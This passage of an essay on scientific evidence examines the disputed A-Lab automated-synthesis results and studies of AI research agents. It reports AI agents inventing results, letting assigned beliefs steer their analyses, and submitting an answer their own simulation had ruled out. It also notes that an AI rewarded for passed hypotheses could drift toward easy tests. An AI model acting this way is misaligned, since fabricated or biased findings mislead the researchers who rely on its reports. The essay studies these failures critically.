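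A dispute from the 1920s shows how simple an independent check can be. Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna watched a screen for faint flashes, which they took as a sign that silicon and some other elements were breaking up under radioactive bombardment. Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge did not see the flashes from silicon. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Vienna and, without telling the assistants, alternated the normal set-up with one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Their reports therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one, which made them worthless as evidence, and Chadwick could show this without knowing whether silicon breaks up.

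### Seventeen days at A-Lab

Reading results was a problem at A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software proposed recipes based on published ones. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and exposed it to X-rays for eight minutes. If the target made up half or less of the product, the software tried another recipe.

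The whole loop depended on software that identified the products from X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal lie in parallel planes. X-rays reflected from neighbouring planes reinforce one another only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between planes, and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. The detector records a peak at 2θ from the direction of the incoming beam. The crystals in a powder face in all directions, so one scan shows peaks from many sets of planes. The positions and heights of the peaks form the diffraction pattern.

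Chemists have matched these patterns to known compounds since at least 1938, when J. D. Hanawalt introduced a method that compares the strongest peaks with an index. If three major peaks line up with those of a known compound, the sample probably contains it. A more thorough method, Rietveld refinement, calculates the entire pattern from a proposed crystal structure, then adjusts quantities such as the spacing of the atoms and the share of each compound until the calculated curve matches the measured one as closely as possible.

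Even a close fit to a diffraction pattern does not prove that the structure is right. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dara* that diffraction gives information about structure but does not directly show which elements are present, so compounds with the same arrangement of atoms can produce very similar patterns. In a mixture, the peaks of one compound can also hide those of another.

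A-Lab used both steps. For each target, A-Lab's developers trained a neural network on simulated patterns, with 200 for every structure the network might need to recognise. A-Lab identified what each sample contained by a vote among 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off. A second program, which had learned by trial and error to reduce the mismatch between the two curves, carried out the Rietveld refinement. The developers gave A-Lab no earlier measurements of the targets, so the targets' patterns came from calculated structures.

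A misreading could also affect later experiments. A-Lab kept a database of the reactions it had observed and used it to skip recipes whose outcomes seemed predictable. Skipping them could shrink the search by up to 80%, but a wrongly recorded reaction could have led the software to skip a recipe that would have worked.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

One target, the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄, shows what went wrong. Its atoms form repeating cubes 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). In the predicted crystal, nickel sits at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. In the disordered version, the two metals are spread randomly across all these positions.

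The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak. Consider planes one cube-width apart, with another plane halfway between each pair. At the angle where reflections from the outer planes reinforce one another, the reflection from the middle plane is exactly out of step. If the metals are mixed at random, every plane has the same average composition and the reflections cancel. In the ordered crystal, planes with half nickel and half magnesium alternate with planes whose metal is all magnesium, so some of the reflection survives. With the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives

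sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183

so θ is about 10.6° and the extra peak should appear at about 21.1°.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found no such peak in A-Lab's pattern. They concluded that the sample was a mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. The size of the cubes supports them. Magnesium oxide has cubes 4.214 ångströms wide and nickel oxide 4.172, and the width in a mixed crystal changes roughly in proportion to its composition. The share of nickel should therefore be about

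(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

which is close to the one quarter in the recipe.

For other metals the extra peaks are too weak to settle the question. Their strength depends on how differently the two metals scatter X-rays, which depends on how many electrons each has. In the magnesium nickel oxide, the nickel ions have 26 electrons and the magnesium ions have 10. In another of A-Lab's targets, an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, the tin and antimony ions both have 46. The ordered and disordered versions of that oxide produce almost identical patterns, so an X-ray scan gives a likelihood ratio close to one and barely helps to tell them apart.

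Chemists had described the disordered version of the lead compound in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues could fit A-Lab's pattern with that known compound and some tin oxide. Since the ordered version did not fit the pattern any better, they saw no reason to conclude that A-Lab had made anything new.

### The critique

Chemistry World (2024) reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, was the first to criticize the paper publicly, on X soon after it appeared. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then contacted him and proposed a fuller analysis. Their group, with Josh Leeman as first author, found four recurring shortcomings among the 36 compounds it counted as claimed successes.

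| Shortfall | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of ordered metals, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Thirty-five of the 36 compounds had at least one shortfall, and many had more than one. The critics also examined seven products in which the target made up less than half of the sample, which brought the total to 43. They concluded that none of the 43 was a new material.

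The critics found the robots' work impressive but traced the errors to the automated Rietveld refinement and to the predictions, which left out disorder. They also objected to looking only for evidence that a target was present. With so many known materials, a chemist who claims a new one should also test whether known compounds could explain the diffraction pattern. Looking only for confirmation can still rule out a target that fits badly, but it tends to attribute to the target patterns that something else produced.

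The critique by Leeman and colleagues has limits. They did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from published graphs, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. For metals that scatter X-rays almost equally, they showed that nobody had demonstrated order, but they did not show that the metals were disordered.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This answers a complaint about untidy analysis, but not the charge that the compounds were already known.

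### The correction

Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that *Nature* published a formal correction in January 2026. In the correction, titled *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that readers could misunderstand their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They also removed one compound because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets.

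The researchers then re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and independent reviewers checked the work. They confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could produce patterns too similar to the targets'. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%. These are not the same 36 compounds as in the critics' table, which included two that people had made by regrinding and reheating A-Lab's products.

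The two sides disagree less than "no new materials" and "36 successes" suggest. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The magnesium nickel oxide meets that standard, though it was one of the two that needed human help, but the critics consider it a known material. The critics showed that the paper had not established the discovery of new materials. The re-analysis supports the more modest claim that A-Lab usually made something with the target's composition and basic structure.

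Some disagreement remains, because the critics thought mixtures of other known compounds explained several of the patterns better. Both sides were reading the same scans. Measuring which elements individual grains contain, for example with an electron microscope, could help resolve the disagreement. The paper described 17 days of experiments, and the correction came about 26 months after the paper. Outside chemists who recognised the compounds started the process that led to the correction, and *Nature* thanked the correspondents who raised the problems.

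Several of A-Lab's developers have since built Dara, software that reports ambiguity, which Fei and colleagues describe. Dara searches through combinations of up to five known structures, adding another structure only if it improves the fit by a set amount. It lists every combination that fits well, so that an expert or a further measurement can distinguish between them. For a suspected mixed crystal, it can compare that reading with a simple mixture of the two end compounds. Dara still chooses from structures in its databases, so it could miss a compound that is not in them.

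*Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which a neural network quickly proposes compounds and Rietveld refinement checks them. The method is meant for laboratories that need to act on a result while an experiment is running, where manual work on each pattern interrupts the automation.

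### Several AI analysts, one dataset

In many fields, researchers have to choose a statistical analysis before they can read a result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

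Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, using four language models and five sets of instructions. The instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging the agent to search for supporting results. All the agents estimated the same quantity, which the researchers had fixed in advance. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected about a third for faults such as invented results.

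The approved analyses still reached different conclusions. On an American election survey, they differed even on whether the link between ideology and policy positions was tighter or looser among people who watched more television news. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported also depended on their instructions. It differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical agents and those most strongly urged to find support.

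The largest gap came from a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Randomisation prevents experienced programmers from choosing the tool more often than beginners, but analysts still have to decide how to handle differences between programmers and tasks, so even a good experiment only reduces the room for disagreement.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an AI agent a belief can be enough to change its conclusion. They gave agents opposite beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. All the agents were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On immigration, the average estimates of agents with opposite beliefs differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers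 with opposing views.

The researchers also shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to attitudes. The agents still disagreed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, with a gap of 0.008. There was no effect to find, so this gap must have come from how the agents chose and interpreted their analyses.

According to their notes, two agents assigned opposite views on immigration both saw that support for welfare was slightly lower where there were more immigrants. The anti-immigration agent treated the pattern as evidence for its position. The other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Both responses are defensible, and a human expert might have made either. The two groups of agents had almost identical results after the first round of models, but the results diverged as the search went on. Choosing which model to report then widened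 the gap.

Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect when they called a hypothesis plausible or implausible without asking for support. Their result may differ from Miao and colleagues' because the latter's agents each had to try 100 models, and a belief has more chances to influence a long search. Fixing the quantity in advance does not seem to explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they did that too.

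An AI reviewer approved 137 of the 160 opposing reports (86%), and a majority of a three-person panel trained in statistics approved 31 of a sample of 40. The approval rates did not differ significantly between the two sides. The reviewers saw only as much detail as a typical publication gives, so they could judge the chosen model but not the other 99 models.

A fuller record of an analysis makes its results easier to judge. The auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study, which could see every step, rejected 57% of the runs by agents strongly encouraged to search for support and 23% of the runs by agents given neutral instructions. Even neutral instructions do not ensure a stable answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results could differ between runs with identical settings, although it tested only one task on one dataset. It recommends running an analysis many times and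 using models from at least two companies.

Miao and colleagues propose reporting how unusual a chosen analysis is. They have AI agents carry out many plausible analyses, then calculate the m-value, the probability that such an analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. In the immigration study by human researchers, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. That suggests some selective reporting, but the result depends on which analyses the AI agents consider plausible. A careful researcher's analysis could also appear extreme if the researcher spotted a problem that all the agents missed.

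### Readers who make the same mistakes

A second reader helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose two readers each wrongly confirm 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will confirm a false claim 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second reader is a copy of the first with the same blind spot, both may confirm the same 10% of false claims, so the second reading would catch no further errors.

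Most pairs of readers will fall somewhere between these extremes. If p is each reader's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors (0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones), the chance that both are wrong is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The table uses an error rate of 10%. It also assumes that each reader confirms 90% of true claims, with the same correlation between readers.

| Correlation between readers | Both confirm a false claim | Likelihood ratio of two confirmations |
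|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 16 |
| 1 | 10% | 9 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes more than half of the likelihood ratio. Adding readers does not necessarily help, because if a shared blind spot makes every reader confirm the same 8% of false claims, a thousand readers will still unanimously confirm that 8%. The 100 votes in A-Lab's software had this weakness because they all came from versions of one network trained on one set of simulated patterns. Their agreement could reveal random errors in the network, but not a structure missing from its training.

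Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may share blind spots inherited from their training data. In their study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited analyses by four models, including itself. It rejected 18% of its own analyses, the lowest rate of the four. Its analyses may have been better, or it may have missed the kinds of faults it makes itself, and the rejection rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

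Miao and colleagues sensibly had an OpenAI model review analyses by an Anthropic model. Its verdict matched the human majority's on 28 of 40 analyses (70%). Two reviewers who approved 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the AI reviewer and the people were finding the same faults. Miao and colleagues prefer a measure of agreement that is less affected by high approval rates, which gives a moderate 0.52.

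How often two readers agree is also a poor measure of how often they make the same mistake unless somebody knows the right answers, since two good readers will often agree because both are right. A laboratory could adapt Chadwick's method by mixing in diffraction patterns from samples that it knows do not contain the target, and counting how often both readers report the target anyway. If they made no joint mistakes on about 300 such patterns, the laboratory could be 95% confident that their joint error rate is below 1%, because a pair with a 1% rate would get through 300 patterns without a joint mistake only about 5% of the time.

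The choice of samples matters as much as their number. For A-Lab, the most useful samples would have been disordered crystals whose diffraction patterns resemble those of the predicted ordered crystals. But someone would have had to suspect that disorder was a problem before including them.

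## Whether researchers change their minds after a result

A researcher can read a result correctly and still keep a belief that the result counts against. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that had to identify an unknown compound from its spectra, including a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms share each kind of position in the molecule. The agent guessed that the compound was a particular isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. One simulated signal came from six hydrogens, while the matching signal in the measured spectrum came from three. The agent wrote that the compound therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations can contain errors.

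That explanation would have been reasonable for a small shift in a signal's position, which a simulation only estimates. But the number of hydrogens follows from the proposed structure, since an isopropyl group contains two identical CH₃ groups with six hydrogens in total. The agent received a sound result and interpreted it correctly, but did not revise its beliefs accordingly, as premise 5 requires.

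Suppose a chemist gives a structure a probability of 0.8 and then sees a spectrum that is ten times more probable under a rival structure. By Bayes' rule, her probability should fall to 0.29. If it stays at 0.8, she hasn't learned from the result. A weaker result might rightly leave her close to 0.8, so researchers who keep a belief have not always failed to learn from the result.

### Following beliefs through an agent's work

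Ríos-García and colleagues ran AI agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. In four, the agent mainly had to carry out a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, it had to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the wiring of a network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

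The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers combined each model with two scaffolds, the software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. The best agents got near-perfect scores on the simplest procedural tasks, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the molecule and ion tasks.

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers sampled 626 traces (complete records of runs). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between related steps, for example from a hypothesis to its test, from evidence to the judgement it informed, and from an old hypothesis to its replacement. The researchers counted evidence as ignored if no arrow led out of it, and a hypothesis as untested if no arrow led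 from it to a test.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested hypothesis | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Belief revised because of contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one trace, an agent asked for molecules matching a formula and received a list of 20 that included the correct answer, but it ignored the list and guessed structures one at a time. Ignored evidence was less common in the tasks with something hidden (60%) than in the procedural ones (82%), but the researchers found that the overall pattern of reasoning changed little from task to task.

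They also started some agents partway through a record of an earlier run. On the molecule and ion tasks, agents that inherited the late steps of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. Few recovered from the earlier mistakes, although in the ion task the replayed steps had also used up some of the limited sample.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot fix these failures and that developers must train models to reason differently. In their statistical model, a measure of reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about more elaborate ones.

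### What the percentages leave open

The headline figure of 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored. If an agent had a 5% chance of overlooking each result, about 68% of runs with 22 results would contain at least one that it overlooked. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful of the three models, had the highest rate. It tended to make more tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused.

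The 71% is also ambiguous. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to replace it, and some procedural tasks hardly need a hypothesis. A better measure of premise 5 would be how often agents revised a hypothesis after evidence contradicted it. The study doesn't report that rate directly, but it counts traces in which a contradiction stayed unresolved: 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude revised a belief because of contrary evidence in more traces (41%) than it left a contradiction unresolved, while GPT-4o did the two about equally often. A trace can contain both, so the comparison is rough, but these numbers are more encouraging than the 71%.

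The labelling may have made the agents look worse than they were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only about 20 messages at a time and was told to omit any arrow it was unsure of, so it could miss an agent's use of a result much later in the run. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its labels and arrows, compared with 92.6% agreement among themselves. But they seem to have judged only what the model supplied, which would not reveal missing arrows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the tested models, so it labelled some of its own work.

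The paper also gives inconsistent rates of revision after contrary evidence. They are 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o in the appendix text, but 41% and 21% in the table. The table fits the overall figure of 26%, so the text is probably wrong.

Most of the experiments were simulations, and the agents had 20 to 40 model calls per task and no memory of earlier ones. There are also no comparable percentages for people. Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, but a student identifying ions might also leave results unused.

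All three models are now well behind the best available, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer ones. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, but it examined where agents look for something unexpected, not whether they revise a belief after finding it.

### Agents and anomalies

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to anomalies, which are results that conflict with what a researcher expects. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive investigations in which the agent chose a question, proposed a study, received the published result and decided what to do next. Sometimes the program returned a plausible but false result instead. Cui counted the agent as spotting the false result only if its next step was to repeat the study.

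Cui asked models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the false results were scientifically valid when shown out of context. Many were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The share they spotted could be even lower during an investigation. Cui's explanation is that agents focus on keeping their account coherent and stop questioning results.

The two measurements are hard to compare, though. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, but an agent that repeated one study in ten at random would spot only 10% of false results. An agent might also doubt a result and investigate it through a different study. And since the false results were plausible by design, believing one provisionally could be reasonable. The more serious failure would be to keep believing it after other studies had contradicted it. Bisht and colleagues cite a simulation by Ding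 and Li (2025) that comes closer to this case, in which language models could extend known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

It would also be a mistake to give up a hypothesis at every anomaly, because an auxiliary assumption may be wrong or the result may be a rare event that the correct theory allows. King therefore wants an AI scientist to keep a register of unexplained observations, linked to the models they challenge. An odd reading might then matter little on its own but a great deal if it were the fifth to point the same way.

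Several projects make agents write down their beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent working from a plan went from hypotheses to tests to evidence without stating a belief and updating it. The agent did both under a protocol that tied every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. *EvoSCM* (2026) has agents maintain several explicit causal models and check each revision against all the evidence so far. These agents explained and predicted results more accurately than ordinary agents, which is some evidence that the software around an AI model can help it revise its beliefs.

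An agent may record a change in its beliefs after a result but change them too much or too little. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the probabilities an agent states with those that Bayes' rule gives for the same evidence. That comparison would identify an agent that reached the right answer but barely responded to its experiments.

### How people compare

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually were.

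Many participants guessed something narrower, such as even numbers increasing by two, then tried triples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and always got a yes. A triple that broke the guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, would also have got a yes, which would have shown that the guess was too narrow. Participants whose first announcement was correct had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

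This preference for supporting evidence became known as confirmation bias. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that testing examples that fit a guess is sometimes the right strategy. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers increasing by two", the triple 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but not the rule, so testing it refutes the guess. Wason's rule was broader than most guesses, so triples that fit those guesses also fit the rule and couldn't refute them.

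Language models behave similarly on such tasks. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) had 12 models discover hidden categories, starting from examples chosen to suggest too narrow a guess, such as three vertebrates when the category was animals. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were examples it predicted would fit its guess. For models that answer without extended reasoning, that share was 66% to 82%, and they succeeded in 33% to 41% of games.

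Jhaveri and colleagues gave models two prompts that psychologists had developed for people, one of which asked for a triple opposite in some way to the last. For the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. The five that did not reason first benefited less, and one of the prompts lowered their average from 19% to 13%. The tendency to seek confirmation therefore depends partly on instructions, at least in capable models.

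These games mostly measure which evidence people and models look for, whereas Ward Edwards studied how people use evidence they already have. In the 1960s he asked people to imagine a bag in which either 70% or 30% of the chips were red, with both equally likely. Someone draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and 8 are red. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 0.97, but people typically answered between 0.7 and 0.8, so they revised in the right direction but too little.

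Working scientists are also slow to accept surprises. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar and his colleagues sat in on molecular biology lab meetings, where unexpected results were common. The scientists usually blamed the method at first, but they often changed their theories when the result kept coming back. This caution is sensible when an experiment has many auxiliary assumptions that could be wrong, but it takes time that the agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' study did not have. There is good evidence that neither AI agents nor individual scientists revise their beliefs reliably, but so far little basis for saying that the agents do it less well.

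### Correction by other people

A defender of premise 5 can answer that science has never depended on open-minded individuals. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston until his death in 1804, but by then most chemists had adopted Lavoisier's theory.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and arriving at the same results as modern science. Popper thought this science would still lack something essential, because nobody else could check Crusoe's results or correct his prejudices. Popper later argued that stubbornness can be useful, since scientists who give up a theory at the first difficulty never learn how strong it is.

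Helen Longino explained in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that when all the scientists in a field share an auxiliary assumption, they don't notice it, but a critic who doesn't share it can point it out. For this to work, she argued, a community needs places to publish criticism, common standards for judging it, and members who respond to it and treat qualified critics as equals.

In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Michael Strevens argues that the essential rule of science is that scientists must settle their public arguments by empirical tests, whatever their private motives. One of his examples is Arthur Eddington, who he believes wanted Einstein to be right and played down photographs that favoured Newton's value for the bending of starlight. Historians dispute this account of the 1919 eclipse observations, but astronomers no longer need to settle the dispute because they have measured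 the effect many times since.

On this view, an AI scientist that never changed its mind could still contribute to a field that revises its conclusions. But this reply depends on conditions that human science meets imperfectly and that AI systems may not meet at all.

Critics must make different assumptions from the proposer. It is doubtful that they will if they are also AI systems, because models from different companies produce such similar hypotheses.

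Critics also need a motive to look for faults. Human scientists can make a reputation by refuting a rival, but Ríos-García and colleagues point out that AI agents face no such consequences. Developers can instead instruct an agent to attack a claim. But if the agent objects to 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, its objections don't help identify which claims are false. Rewarding critics for objections that later experiments confirm would give them a reason to be selective.

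Finally, critics need the data. A-Lab's critics had to reconstruct its measurements from published graphs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which a scientist can question an "audit agent" with access to the AI system's code, logs and saved states. The scientist can ask about analyses that a finished paper would leave out, but the audit agent is also an AI, so its answers may need checking.

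### Three copies of one model

Suppose that copies of one model, A, do all the work. The proposer tests a hypothesis and reports the result, the critic looks for faults, and the reader drops the claim if it accepts the critic's objection. Take 100 false claims that have passed their first test. Any model could detect the fault in 60 of them. The other 40 rest on assumptions that A never checks, such as the assumption that any current through a battery pellet must come from ions.

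If the critic finds 80% of the faults it can notice and the reader accepts 90% of sound objections, the three copies drop 60 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43, of the false claims. They keep about 57, including all 40 that rest on A's unquestioned assumptions.

Suppose we add a second model, B, which is just as good and questions 30 of those 40 assumptions. Of every 100 false claims B proposes, 40 rest on assumptions that B never questions, and A questions 30 of these. Suppose also that a reader accepts only 30% of objections to its own assumptions, because it is harder to persuade about those.

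| Proposer | Critic | Reader | False claims kept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 57 |
| A | A | B | 57 |
| A | B | A | 50 |
| B | A | A | 35 |
| A | B | B | 35 |

Replacing only the reader changes nothing, because the critic never raises the objections that B would accept. Replacing only the critic helps a little. B finds 24 more faults, but the reader shares the proposer's assumptions and accepts only about 7 of the objections. Replacing only the proposer helps much more, because the critic and the reader can both question most of B's assumptions.

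Some developers already mix models. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) describe a research assistant that mainly uses models from Google and OpenAI for coding, and Claude or OpenAI's reasoning models for reviewing. They chose the models by trial and error and did not measure whether the reviewers make different mistakes.

An experiment can make up for a reader that shares the proposer's assumptions. Suppose the critic B tests its objection that electrons might be carrying the current by measuring the pellet with electrodes that block ions. If A accepts 90% of objections backed by such a measurement, the number of false claims kept falls from 50 to 35, the same as if B had also been the reader. This works only if A responds to the measurement, unlike the agent that submitted the isopropyl ester.

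The other two conditions matter at least as much as having different models. If the critic were given only a polished report, or had no incentive to look closely, it might find 20% of the faults instead of 80%. Then 84 of the 100 false claims would survive, even with B as both critic and reader.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out true claims that critics wrongly challenge. The result depends heavily on how much A and B differ. If each challenged only 10 of the other's 40 assumptions, replacing the proposer would leave 50 false claims instead of 35. Claims that rest on assumptions neither model challenges would remain under every arrangement in the table. Correcting them requires an outside critic, such as the chemists who recognised A-Lab's compounds.

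## How the choice of experiments can mislead

Researchers who record every result honestly, read it correctly and revise their beliefs accordingly can still end up believing something false, because they can respond only to experiments that somebody runs. Premise 6 requires someone to run the experiments that would expose errors, so a badly chosen series of experiments can violate it even if every report is accurate.

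In 1939 the physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life with a net whose holes are two inches wide. After many casts, the man concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. His measurements are correct and fit his conclusion, but smaller fish slip through the net. His catch would look the same whether or not the sea contained them, so even a thousand casts have a combined likelihood ratio of one.

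Eddington told the story to argue that physicists can discover some laws by examining their own methods of observation. The story also illustrates a common problem in laboratories. Chemists whose furnace reaches only 1,000 °C may wrongly conclude that a family of compounds contains no good conductors if the good ones form only at higher temperatures.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo explains what makes a test informative in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). In her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have produced a less favourable result if the hypothesis were false. The fisherman's catch meets only the first condition, so his test provides very little information.

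Compare two tests that true hypotheses pass 95% of the time. False hypotheses pass the easy test 90% of the time, but they pass the severe test only 10% of the time. One pass of the easy test has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and ten independent passes have a ratio of

(0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7

A single pass of the severe test has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. The table shows what this means for a hypothesis with a prior of 50%.

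| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of the easy test | 1.06 | 51% |
| Ten passes of the easy test | 1.7 | 63% |
| One pass of the severe test | 9.5 | 90% |
| Two passes of the severe test | 90 | 99% |

A false hypothesis has a 35% chance of passing the easy test ten times in a row. It would take 42 passes in a row to provide as much evidence as one pass of the severe test, and even a true hypothesis has only a 12% chance of passing that many times.

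An ordinary resistance measurement is an easy test of the claim that ions carry the current through a battery pellet, and a measurement with ion-blocking electrodes is a much more severe one. A laboratory could repeat the ordinary measurement ten times and report ten real successes. Even the ratio of 1.7 would then be too high, because a pellet that leaks electrons and passes once will probably pass every time.

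Developers could unintentionally push an AI scientist towards easy tests. If they reward it whenever one of its hypotheses passes, it gets the same average reward from the easy test as from the severe one when the hypothesis is true, and nine times as much when the hypothesis is false.

Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, so the odds in the table are a translation of her idea into the terms of Bayes' rule. Mayo (2000) criticised accounts of evidence based only on the logical relationship between a hypothesis and the data. She argued that, in practice, scientists also need to know how the data were generated. A Bayesian can accept this by asking how probable the whole report was, including the choice of what to test and what to publish, though readers often lack the information to do so.

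### Publishing only the disappointing studies

Fair tests can also mislead if readers see only some of the results. Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the standard treatment works for 50%. Doctors run many studies of the new treatment with ten patients each. By chance, 37% of the studies will have five or fewer successes, which shows no advantage over the standard treatment. Someone who publishes only those studies will mislead readers, even though all the published data are real.

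The published studies will average about 44 successes per 100 patients. Imagine a reader who thinks the treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time and considers both equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Ten published studies with 44 successes and 56 failures therefore multiply the odds by

1.5⁴⁴⁻⁵⁶ = 1.5⁻¹² ≈ 1/130

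The reader is now more than 99% sure that the new treatment is worse than the standard one. To get ten such studies, the publisher would have to run about 27. Together, those 27 would have about 162 successes and 108 failures, which favour the treatment by about three billion to one.

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled this kind of selection to understand how the American tobacco industry responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 the industry set up a research committee, which sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasising research favourable to the industry. Drawing on the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, Weatherall and colleagues distinguish two tactics: promoting independent research that suited the industry, and funding the industry's own studies but publishing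 only the favourable results.

The scientists in the model choose between a familiar action that succeeds half the time and a newer one that, unknown to them, succeeds slightly more often. In each round, the scientists who prefer the newer action try it a fixed number of times. They share the results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no experiments and start out sceptical of the newer action. They listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who passes on only results that make the newer action look worse.

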